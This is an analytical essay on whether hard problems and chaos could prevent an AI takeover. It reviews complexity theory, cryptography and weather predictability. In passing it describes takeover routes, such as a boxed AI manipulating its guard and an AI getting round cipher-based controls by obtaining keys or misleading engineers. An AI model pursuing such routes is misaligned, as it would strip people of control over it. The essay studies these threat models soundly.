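# Does computational intractability protect against AI takeover?

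## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day two months from now. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says atmospheric simulations are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess from local climate records. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, puts the limit at two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster would not be able to forecast two months ahead either, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless.

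For some problems in computer science, every known method takes so long that no computer could finish. Some writers conclude from such limits that an advanced AI could not seize power from humanity, or would gain little by trying. Others accept the limits but reject the conclusion. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots trying to defeat humanity would need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones humans got from evolution, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

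### Takeover, superintelligence, intractability

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain power over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. The power must be irreversible, so an AI that breaks into a company's servers and loses access a week later has not taken over. A takeover could be gradual and nonviolent, and could involve many systems. For example, people could hand over one decision after another for decades and then find that they cannot reverse the process.

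This definition of takeover is wider than the "loss of control" scenario that Barak and Edelman describe in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. In that scenario, AI systems pursue long-term goals at odds with human interests and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. Barak and Edelman set aside the harm that people may do by using AI as a weapon or for surveillance. The definition here also excludes that harm, as long as people stay in charge of the systems.

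A takeover also differs from a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself or builds its own successors so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence within weeks or even minutes. Naam argues mainly against a hard takeoff in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Hertling (2014) agrees in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* that no hard takeoff is coming, but still expects a future that is probably out of human control, because people will copy a working AI onto more and faster machines. So a good argument against a hard takeoff doesn't rule out a takeover.

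Superintelligence has a looser and a stricter meaning in this debate. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Sotala, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. Heninger and Johnson use the term for an agent with as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. They choose this extreme because anything that agent cannot do, no weaker agent can do either. This is a good way to show that there is a ceiling on capability, but it doesn't show how far below the ceiling humans are.

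Bostrom also separates superintelligence by speed (a mind that thinks faster), by numbers (many smaller minds working together) and by quality (a mind that thinks better). Barak and Edelman translate speed into the clock rate of a processor and numbers into parallel computing, and they find quality poorly defined. Speed and numbers both amount to more computation, and an intractable problem can remain unsolved with almost any amount of it. Quality, if it means anything, would include the ability to notice when a problem does not need to be solved.

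In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that the word "intelligence" is too vague to support any argument about what machines can or cannot do, and wants to base the discussion on the mathematics of hard problems instead. Sotala uses a working definition. He starts with intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then redefines it as skill at learning, from small amounts of data, to predict which actions will best further one's goals. Under this definition, a limit on prediction is also a limit on intelligence, which is why weather forecasting is relevant to an argument about power.

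A problem is intractable if no real agent could have enough time, computing power or precision to solve it. A real agent here can be a person, a government, an AI, or all the computers on Earth working together. An intractable problem may have a definite answer that nobody will ever reach.

A subproblem is a problem that a particular plan must solve to reach its goal, but that another plan may avoid. Suppose a spy wants to read an encrypted message. Adams explains that sound cryptography forces anyone without the key to solve a hard problem. Breaking the cipher is therefore a subproblem of the plan to decode the message without the key, but not of the plan to steal the key. Reading the message is intractable only if every plan for doing so contains an intractable subproblem.

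### Three sources of difficulty

"Too hard for any intelligence" can mean several things, and the debate often runs them together.

Computational complexity theory studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. For example, a salesman visiting 10 cities, including his own, has 181,440 possible round trips to choose from. With 20 cities, he has about 61 million billion. Some methods are much faster than trying every route, but the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), and nobody knows a fast method that finds the best route in every case. Even though the salesman knows all the distances, he can run out of computing time before he finds the best route.

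Other cases are chaotic, meaning that the error in a forecast grows with time. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a disk. The rules that govern the ball are simple and take little computation to apply, but nobody can measure the starting position precisely enough to predict the ball's path for long.

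Sometimes the agent cannot obtain the information at all. If two ministers talk in a room without microphones, nobody outside knows what they said, and no amount of computation will recover their words from data that do not contain them. In a few cases, the knowledge is physically impossible to obtain. Heninger and Johnson point to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can then amplify it. More often, somebody could find out by asking or waiting but has not yet done so.

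With both complexity and chaos, difficulty grows exponentially, so a huge increase in resources brings only a small gain. If each extra city doubles the work of planning a route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. Similarly, if the error in a forecast doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days. Missing information does not follow this pattern, since a million computers may not help while a single overheard remark may resolve the question.

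Real problems usually mix all of these. Sotala names three limits on long-range prediction: uncertain data, uncertain models and the computing time available. Weather forecasters face all three. They have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, their simulations are imperfect, and they must finish a forecast before the weather arrives. Barak and Edelman extend the point to companies and countries, where horizons are long and the outcome depends on many people who are each hard to predict. They put the word "chaotic" in quotation marks, and the caution is warranted because, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge, inherent unpredictability is harder to prove for such messy systems than for simple textbook examples.

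The remedies differ as well. A travelling salesman can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. A pinball player cannot calculate the whole game in advance, but can use the flippers as the ball comes down.

### The hardness argument

The hardness argument is the claim that, because some problems are intractable for any intelligence, an AI could not take over, or would have little advantage in trying. Its defenders rarely lay it out step by step, and they do not all rely on the same steps. Put together from their writings, it has four premises:

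1. Taking control from humanity requires solving certain problems, such as foreseeing how governments, markets and individual people will respond to a long series of moves.
2. Those problems are intractable for any intelligence.
3. What an agent cannot predict, it cannot steer.
4. So greater intelligence gives little advantage over humans.

Premise 1 fits some plans very well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story that people tell about advanced AI. An AI confined to a box says something to its guard, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a chain of events follows that no human could have understood. Such a plan depends entirely on long-range prediction of human behaviour, so it fails if that prediction is too limited. This example doesn't show that an AI would have to rely on such plans.

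Premise 2 relies on mathematical results about certain precisely defined problems. These results are strong, but the premise requires that they, or something like them, apply to the actual tasks that a bid for power would involve.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it to connect what an agent can calculate or foresee, which is the subject of complexity theory and chaos theory, with what an agent can bring about, which is what matters for takeover. Without this premise, even if someone proved that nobody can predict human societies, an AI might still be able to push them in the direction it wanted by acting, watching the result and acting again.

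Premise 4 is presented with the word "so", but it follows from the other three only if humans are already close to the limit. Nobody can forecast the weather for a day two months ahead, but one forecaster may still be far better than another at five days. Sotala makes the general point that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are particularly near them. Headroom is the gap between human performance at a task and the best performance physically possible. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways it can be small. The task may be so easy that humans do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They find some tasks of the hard sort and think that many others have plenty of headroom. Premise 4 holds only if the tasks that decide a struggle for power have little.

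Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, which deals only with complexity, makes a further assumption explicit. In his version, an AI can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, slightly larger problems bring only slightly greater rewards, and slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run. Premise 4 includes all three claims. An AI could be only a little better at a task and still end up much better off, so the argument has to assume that both differences are small. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but disputes its premises.

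The argument comes in two versions, and the stronger one concludes that takeover is impossible. This holds only if every route to power requires solving an intractable problem, so a single workable route that avoids such problems would refute it. Adams comes closest to holding this version. He describes hard problems as material for boxes that no intelligence can escape, and he expects naturally occurring problems to box AIs in even if nobody builds the boxes on purpose. But he says only that this will "probably" happen, and he does not claim to have a worked-out method for turning the guarantees of cryptography into guarantees about AI.

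The weak conclusion is that an AI's advantage would be smaller than many people fear. Barak and Edelman defend a version of this, accepting that someone could build an AI that makes and carries out long-term plans but denying that it would have an insurmountable advantage over humans with their own AI tools. A claim about degree is easier to defend than a claim of impossibility, because one clever plan doesn't refute it. It is also less reassuring, because the safety it offers depends on how large the AI's remaining advantage is and how large an advantage is needed to win.

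### A short history

According to Sotala, writers were citing the unpredictability of the environment as a limit on AI by 2010. In February 2014 Naam, a science-fiction author, brought computational complexity into the discussion in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In an updated version on his own site, he concludes that the first smarter-than-human mind "won't take over the world". Hertling replied that same month. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, also replied in 2014 with *Complexity no bar to AI*, which he has since revised. A LessWrong post with the same title recommends the essay. The post's author first held that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI could do with it, but later replaced that claim with a weaker one. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman shifted attention from self-improvement to long-term strategy.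 In spring 2023 Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, turned to chaos theory and applied it to the human brain, among other things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* responds to arguments of this type by accepting that the limits are real but denying that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On 28 April 2026 Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, returned to complexity theory and made the boldest version of the argument so far.

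## What computational complexity rules out

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problems get larger. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ steps for a problem of size n. Alphabetizing a list of names is in P. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check within the same kind of limit, whether or not it can find them quickly.

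Suppose a travelling salesman wants a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres. If someone hands him a route, he only has to add up the distances to check it, so his question is in NP. Finding such a route is much harder. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips through n cities, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take almost two years for 20 cities and about 10,000 times the age of the universe for 30. Faster methods exist, but the best ones guaranteed to work on every map still need roughly twice as much work for each added city.

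Finding the shortest tour and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit are both NP-hard, so a fast method for either could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which has been unresolved since 1971. Most experts expect that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

The difference between a fixed power and an exponential shows up when someone buys a better computer:

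| Steps needed for n elements | What a machine a million times faster can handle in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | a million times as many elements |
| n² | 1,000 times as many |
| n³ | 100 times as many |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 more |

The last row follows because doubling a number 20 times multiplies it by about a million. If taking over the world required solving a large problem of this kind exactly, a far more powerful AI would be barely closer to succeeding than humans are.

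### The case for a barrier

In the passages Gwern quotes, Naam starts by pointing out that problems in computational chemistry are still hard, although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take N² steps for a problem of size N.

He then applies the idea to AIs that design better AIs. If designing a mind is an N² problem, he calculates, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, the AI could design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team could, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2. But the calculation assumes that the team could only design a mind at its own level, when in his example it has just built one twice as intelligent.

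Naam's follow-up post uses a more consistent model, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence and every designer has the same time and equipment, an AI at level 2 can build one at about 2.8, which can build one at about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Naam concludes from similar curves that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. That may be right, but if level 1 is the human team, the series ends with a machine four times as capable as the team. Gwern argues that self-improvement matters if it stops anywhere above human level, and adds that an AI could copy itself instead of designing a less intelligent successor. A problem that takes n² steps is also in P, so Naam's model describes diminishing returns and doesn't depend on intractability.

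Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes how machine intelligence could grow without limit but never explode. In chess, exponential improvements in the input bring only linear improvements in play. If designing machines is like chess, and intelligence therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten doesn't claim to know whether designing machines is like chess, and treats it as a question for complexity theory.

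In a 2018 Scientific American essay, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, argues that digital computers did not make mathematicians obsolete because each gain in computing power made a new class of problems solvable, but only with human help. NASA once employed people to do calculations by hand, and it now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human computers in the 1960s. Since theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, Myhrvold expects people who work at that boundary to have jobs, "at least for now".

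Myhrvold was writing about employment, so his essay supports the hardness argument only indirectly. He also doesn't seem to regard complexity as a permanent obstacle to human-level AI. Boyle (2025), in *Prediction*, reports Myhrvold saying that AI is three to five "miracles" away from matching human intelligence, that this could take ten years or happen tomorrow, and that he thinks "we'll get there".

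Adams applies complexity theory to the fear of superintelligence. His essay appears on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm, and opposes drastic measures such as nationalising the AI industry. Adams stresses that the theory applies to any machine that works on principles engineers already know, and that it classifies problems by every possible method of solving them, including methods nobody has thought of. In his view, people who imagine a superintelligence usually assume it has godlike computing power, then ask whether it could deceive people or seize the power grid. He thinks that assumption is wrong, because any mind that processes information faces hard problems everywhere.

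### Exact answers to every case

Adams is right that cleverness cannot get around a theorem, but the theorems are too narrow to support his conclusion. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, if a problem is NP-hard and P and NP differ, then nobody, not even a superintelligence, has a deterministic method that solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the instance's size. This result concerns exact solutions to all instances, including the worst, as their size grows without limit. An agent in the world has one instance of a certain size, and a slightly wrong answer is often good enough.

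The worst instances can also be rare. Gwern cites a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities that was solved exactly. Bill Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours of those pubs has more than 200,000 digits, and the proof rules out enormous numbers of them at once. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, was the first problem shown to be this hard, but engineers now solve it routinely to check software and plan operations. In an extreme case Gwern describes, a planning program handled a formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write the formula.

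An agent that will accept an approximation can handle larger problems. Gwern's example is a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Cook's group has since found a tour of more than two million stars that is within about 0.002%. A shipping company or a general moving troops would gain almost nothing by closing gaps this small.

The reply that a solution only needs to be approximate works for some hard problems but not others, because some are hard even to approximate well. One example is satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula, where each clause contains conditions on three different variables and holds if at least one condition is met. Setting each variable to true or false by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight possible combinations of values makes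 a clause fail. Theorists have proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

A method that makes random choices may be much faster than one that never errs, and the user can repeat it until a wrong answer is less likely than a hardware fault. But most theorists doubt that randomness makes NP-hard problems easy in general.

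Specialisation often helps more, because a method that doesn't have to handle every input can use what its designer knows about the inputs that actually turn up. Sorting n items by comparing them takes on the order of n log n steps, but a method made for whole numbers in a limited range can sort them in about n. Standard sorting software also exploits the fact that real lists are often partly in order already. Similarly, an AI that had studied one country's electricity network would not need a method that worked for every possible network.

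Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, meaning how long each step takes on a particular machine with a particular program. Two agents can face the same growth curve while one is thousands of times faster. Gwern argues that this speedup is a significant advantage because it lets the faster agent handle inputs several times as large. He is right for problems whose running time grows as n² or n³, but not for those whose running time doubles with each added element. Gwern also points out that a powerful agent can acquire more hardware, which Naam's second post assumes it cannot do, but extra hardware likewise helps little with exponential problems.

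Quantum computers are a partial exception. They could simulate molecules far more efficiently than ordinary computers, which would weaken Naam's example from chemistry, but nobody knows how to make them solve NP-hard problems quickly.

Most of the useful ways around intractability therefore involve noticing that the agent doesn't face an exponential problem, because its instance is typical, has special structure, or needs only a good answer rather than an optimal one. Noticing this takes insight, and a more intelligent agent would presumably be better at it.

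### Go, proteins and theorems

Board games are a convenient test because complexity theorists have analysed them and machines play them. On boards of unlimited size, working out who wins from a given position in chess or Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. No computer has solved Go even on the standard board. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone in 2017, and plays both better than any human. According to Gwern, by 2018 a human partner no longer improved the play of the best Go programs.

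Gwern uses Go as a counterexample to Myhrvold, whose essay mentions chess and Go as games that machines already play at superhuman levels. If computational difficulty kept machines from overtaking humans, it should have done so in Go. This objection is a little unfair to Myhrvold, who also relies on the variety of tasks that make up intelligence. But it does show that humans won't necessarily stay competitive at a task just because no computer can solve it. Neither humans nor machines can play Go perfectly, but the best humans were far enough from perfect play for a machine to surpass them.

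Protein folding more closely resembles the problems that worry Naam, who mentions that some important cases are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and theorists have shown that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. The number of possible shapes is far too large to search. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which succeeded in 2020, instead learned from known structures how natural sequences tend to fold. *Introductory Notes* (*Dædalus*, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

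A common explanation is that natural proteins were never the hard cases. No known physical process solves NP-hard problems quickly, and a protein that took centuries to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has kept sequences that fold readily. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, another LessWrong post, objects that this reasoning assumes, without showing, that folding is easy for all proteins relevant to life. It adds that the success of one very large model doesn't prove the problem was always tractable. The objection is partly right, since AlphaFold predicts most but not all natural proteins well and may do much worse on arbitrary sequences. But the hardness argument depends on the opposite assumption, that an AI will face the hard cases, and natural proteins mostly weren't hard. Someone who wants a protein for a purpose can also design one that folds predictably.

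Mathematics shows the same pattern. No program can settle every mathematical statement, and even finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Mathematicians have still proved many theorems, because they work on particular statements and look for structure in them. An AI can do that too, and by 2026 AI systems were producing research mathematics. These results don't contradict the theorems that Myhrvold cites, since some problems remain out of reach for any computer. But they undermine the argument that such problems guarantee a lasting supply of work for humans, because an AI can also search for better methods that make more problems solvable.

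In the passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson observes that if P and NP differ, the resulting limitation plausibly applies to brains as much as to electronic computers, so it doesn't show which will do better. He remarks that robots would therefore need only better rules of thumb than ours. He adds that a proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

Two players can be equally unable to solve Go while one of them always wins. Defenders of the hardness argument therefore can't assume that humans and AI would be nearly equal just because both face the same computational limits. Gwern also argues that small advantages can compound.

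### How much a hardness proof is worth as evidence

*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the extreme position that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. In a comment, its author points to engines and computer chips. Designing either by blind trial and error would involve a combinatorial explosion, so someone who didn't know that humans had designed modern chips might have guessed it was impossible. The author considers this only weak evidence that the technologies an AI might want are achievable, which is about right, since we hear less about the designs that nobody found.

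A more moderate view, which seems the most reasonable, is that a problem's complexity class is some evidence of how hard it will be in practice, but not decisive evidence. Most versions of the airline scheduling problem, for example, are NP-hard, and although airlines spend heavily on it, their schedules are probably still some way from the best possible. If a problem is NP-hard, we should expect exact solutions to require a great deal of computation at some size, and we should doubt any story in which an AI effortlessly finds the perfect plan. How much this evidence counts depends on whether the task needs an exact answer, whether its instances have structure to exploit, and above all whether the instances arise naturally or are chosen by an opponent, who has a reason to pick the hardest ones.

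### Ciphers

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average for randomly chosen keys, but easy for anyone who holds the key. An NP-hardness proof would not be enough, because it concerns only the worst case, and a cipher that is usually easy to break is useless. No one has proved that suitable problems exist, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that they do. The evidence that they exist is that skilled people have attacked the leading ciphers for decades and failed. Programmers made enormous progress on travelling salesman and satisfiability problems during the same period, so the failure is unlikely to be due to a general lack of ingenuity.

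In cryptography, exponential growth favors the defender. A common 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to go through them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, so 20 more bits cancel out a millionfold increase in the attacker's speed. This protection holds only if the cipher is as hard to break as people believe. A large quantum computer would break some widely used ciphers, so their users have begun to replace them. Still, it is entirely plausible that a superintelligence could not break a well-chosen cipher, and even *10 quick takes* predicts that some ciphers would remain secure against one.

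This gives Adams a real example of a box that intelligence alone cannot open. People build ciphers on purpose to obstruct only those without the key, whereas a natural hard problem obstructs everyone, including the people trying to contain an AI. If the controls of a power station accept only commands signed with a secret key, an AI without the key cannot forge a command, however well it reasons.

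The protection covers only what the cipher guards. The signature on the command does not stop the AI from obtaining the key, or from giving bad advice to the engineer who has it. Attackers usually defeat secure systems through stolen keys, faulty software or human mistakes, and seldom by breaking the mathematics. A cipher also doesn't help if people give the AI the key because they want it to run the power station. *10 quick takes* gives a more drastic example, arguing that it hardly matters whether a superintelligence can crack the keys to your bitcoin wallet if it can take you and your computer apart. That example presupposes a technology that may not be possible, but an AI could get around a cipher without exotic technology. To contain an AI with computationally hard problems, engineers would have to use them to block every route it could take to power, and they know how to do this only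 for routes that require a cryptographic key.

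## How chaos limits prediction

Chaos limits prediction even for a computer with unlimited time, because the forecaster doesn't know the system's starting state precisely and computing can't supply that knowledge. Unlimited time would be enough for problems such as finding the shortest route through any number of cities or trying every key to a 128-bit cipher.

Chaotic systems are deterministic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the same starting state always leads to the same history. But even a small change in that state leads to a very different history. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz drew attention to this sensitivity in 1963, when he found it in a simple model of the weather.

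In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially while the range of possible states stays fixed, so an error eventually becomes as large as that range. Exponential growth alone is not enough for chaos. If two savings accounts differ by a penny, compound interest makes the difference grow exponentially, but the balances are still easy to predict because the difference remains the same tiny fraction of the total.

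### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast small errors grow. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, then after a time t it will have grown to roughly

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is an average over a long stretch of the system's motion. A positive λ means that errors grow, and they double every 0.69/λ units of time.

Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast reaches that point when δ × e^(λt) = Δ, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

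t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon depends only logarithmically on the initial error. If a forecaster's initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, doubling the horizon requires reducing it to a millionth, and tripling the horizon requires a billionth. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns". The exponent λ matters much more, since halving it doubles the horizon, but λ is usually a property of the system that the forecaster can't change.

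The formula is an approximation. It assumes the error is still small, and it uses an average rate, although most chaotic systems are easier to predict from some states than others.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the ball loses no speed when it hits them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are at least L = 5 cm wide. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

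Suppose the ball's path would pass the centre of a disk at a distance b if the disk were not in the way. The ball then hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. A second path, shifted sideways by a tiny distance db, hits at an angle that differs by dθ, and db = R cos θ dθ. Since the ball rebounds at the same angle at which it arrives, the two paths leave the disk with an angle of 2dθ between them. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

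2L dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db

The inequality holds because cos θ is never more than 1. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it. Heninger leaves out uncertainty about the ball's velocity, which would make the error larger.

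The horizon formula shows what better measurement buys:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometre) | 11.9 |

Measuring to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times more precise but extends the prediction by only ten bounces. That is still a large gain for someone who could predict only two. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with sharper cameras or more precise machining might beat people at predicting the ball's motion after eight bounces. So even with logarithmic returns to precision, a superintelligence could gain a large lead where humans still measure crudely.

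Heninger says that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems to be wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be definite, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows an initial error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Roughness and the jiggling of atoms in the disks would limit prediction well before the uncertainty principle did. But the mistake hardly affects his conclusion, because shrinking the error another ten million times only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22.

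### Why more computing power doesn't help

Anyone could trace the pinball's path with a straightedge and compass, as Heninger points out, so a faster computer would barely help predict it.

This is clearer in an even simpler chaotic system, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. If an instrument measures the starting number to 30 binary digits, or about one part in a billion, each step removes one of those digits. After 30 steps, the number depends entirely on digits that nobody measured. No computer, however powerful, could recover them from the first 30, because every possible continuation is consistent with the measurement.

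Chaos limits prediction because the present state can't be measured exactly, whereas the travelling salesman problem is hard only because of the computing time it takes. The limit from chaos is firmer than the limit from NP-hardness in that it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and no algorithm could get around it. But an agent can sometimes predict further ahead by measuring more accurately. Computing can also help a little, since a good program can combine many past observations into a better estimate of the present state.

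Heninger and Johnson present chaos as a reply to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. Such an intelligence would need exact knowledge, because with approximate knowledge of a chaotic system it could not predict the distant future even approximately. Heninger and Johnson add that knowledge is always somewhat inexact, because instruments have finite precision, theories may fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, and no system is perfectly isolated from its surroundings.

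Quantum mechanics does not make the pinball's path more predictable. Heninger explains that when the ball is described as a quantum wave, the wave's centre follows the classical path while its width grows at the same rate as the error in a classical prediction. After a dozen or so bounces, the wave covers much of the board, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball at each place.

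### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that. Heninger and Johnson's figure of ten days is roughly how far ahead simulations can predict the weather now, whereas two weeks is an estimate of how far ahead any forecaster could.

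The atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the horizon formula alone implies, because it contains motions of many sizes and the small ones change fastest. An error in the position of a thundercloud grows within hours, while an error in a weather system the size of a continent takes days to grow. As forecasters remove the large errors, they are left with smaller ones that grow faster, so λ rises as δ falls. If λ stayed fixed, forecasters could extend the limit forever, though ever more slowly.

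Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* illustrates the result with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, halving it again adds less than two, and infinitely many halvings give

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days

On this account, no improvement in measurement can extend prediction beyond a finite horizon, which is a much stronger limit than logarithmic returns. Simulations based on the laws of physics support this account. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances in these simulations grow quickly where warm air rises and water vapour condenses, then spread to larger scales and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

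The number is approximate. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, two almost identical simulations took 17 days to diverge completely in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim make the most serious recent challenge to the limit on weather prediction. They used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases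 that they adjusted over a longer period, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and statistically better than chance for 33.

The reported skill beyond 30 days is therefore real, but only for reproducing past weather. Vonich and Hakim say their result proves that such starting states exist, but that nobody yet knows how to find them in time for a real forecast. If they are right, the large-scale atmosphere is about twice as predictable as meteorologists thought. Their changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, which supports their conclusion.

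The alternative explanation is that Vonich and Hakim fitted GraphCast's forecast to the known outcome. Chaos makes this easier because small changes to the starting state have large effects weeks later, and an optimiser that knows the outcome can use them to steer the forecast towards it. The adjusted states may then compensate for GraphCast's errors without being closer to the true state of the atmosphere. In Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learned model, the same adjusted states reduced the error by at most 21%. That reduction came on the fourth day, when the error in GraphCast fell by 62%.

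In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) made small corrections to GraphCast's internal parameters instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 starting dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting state. A good fit to known weather therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. Vonich and Hakim write that possible overfitting makes them less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit on predictability.

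GraphCast may also be unsuited to this question. Selz and Craig showed earlier that machine-learned weather models lack the explosive early growth of tiny errors seen in physical simulations. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds the same weakness in four newer models that forecast probabilities. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute it to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems, but not how errors spread from one to the other. They tested four official versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time showed faster error growth and made useful forecasts for only 2 days. However, a model that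 runs 24 times as often also has more chances to add its own mistakes, which could explain part of the difference.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues emphasise that AI weather models are still chaotic. The models beat the best physical simulations on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power, but mostly within the old two-week window. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year, and many drifted, stopped reproducing the seasons or broke down entirely. Two weeks is a well-supported estimate of the limit for predicting day-to-day weather, though the true limit may be twice as long. Even that would be too short to predict next year's storms.

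### What remains predictable

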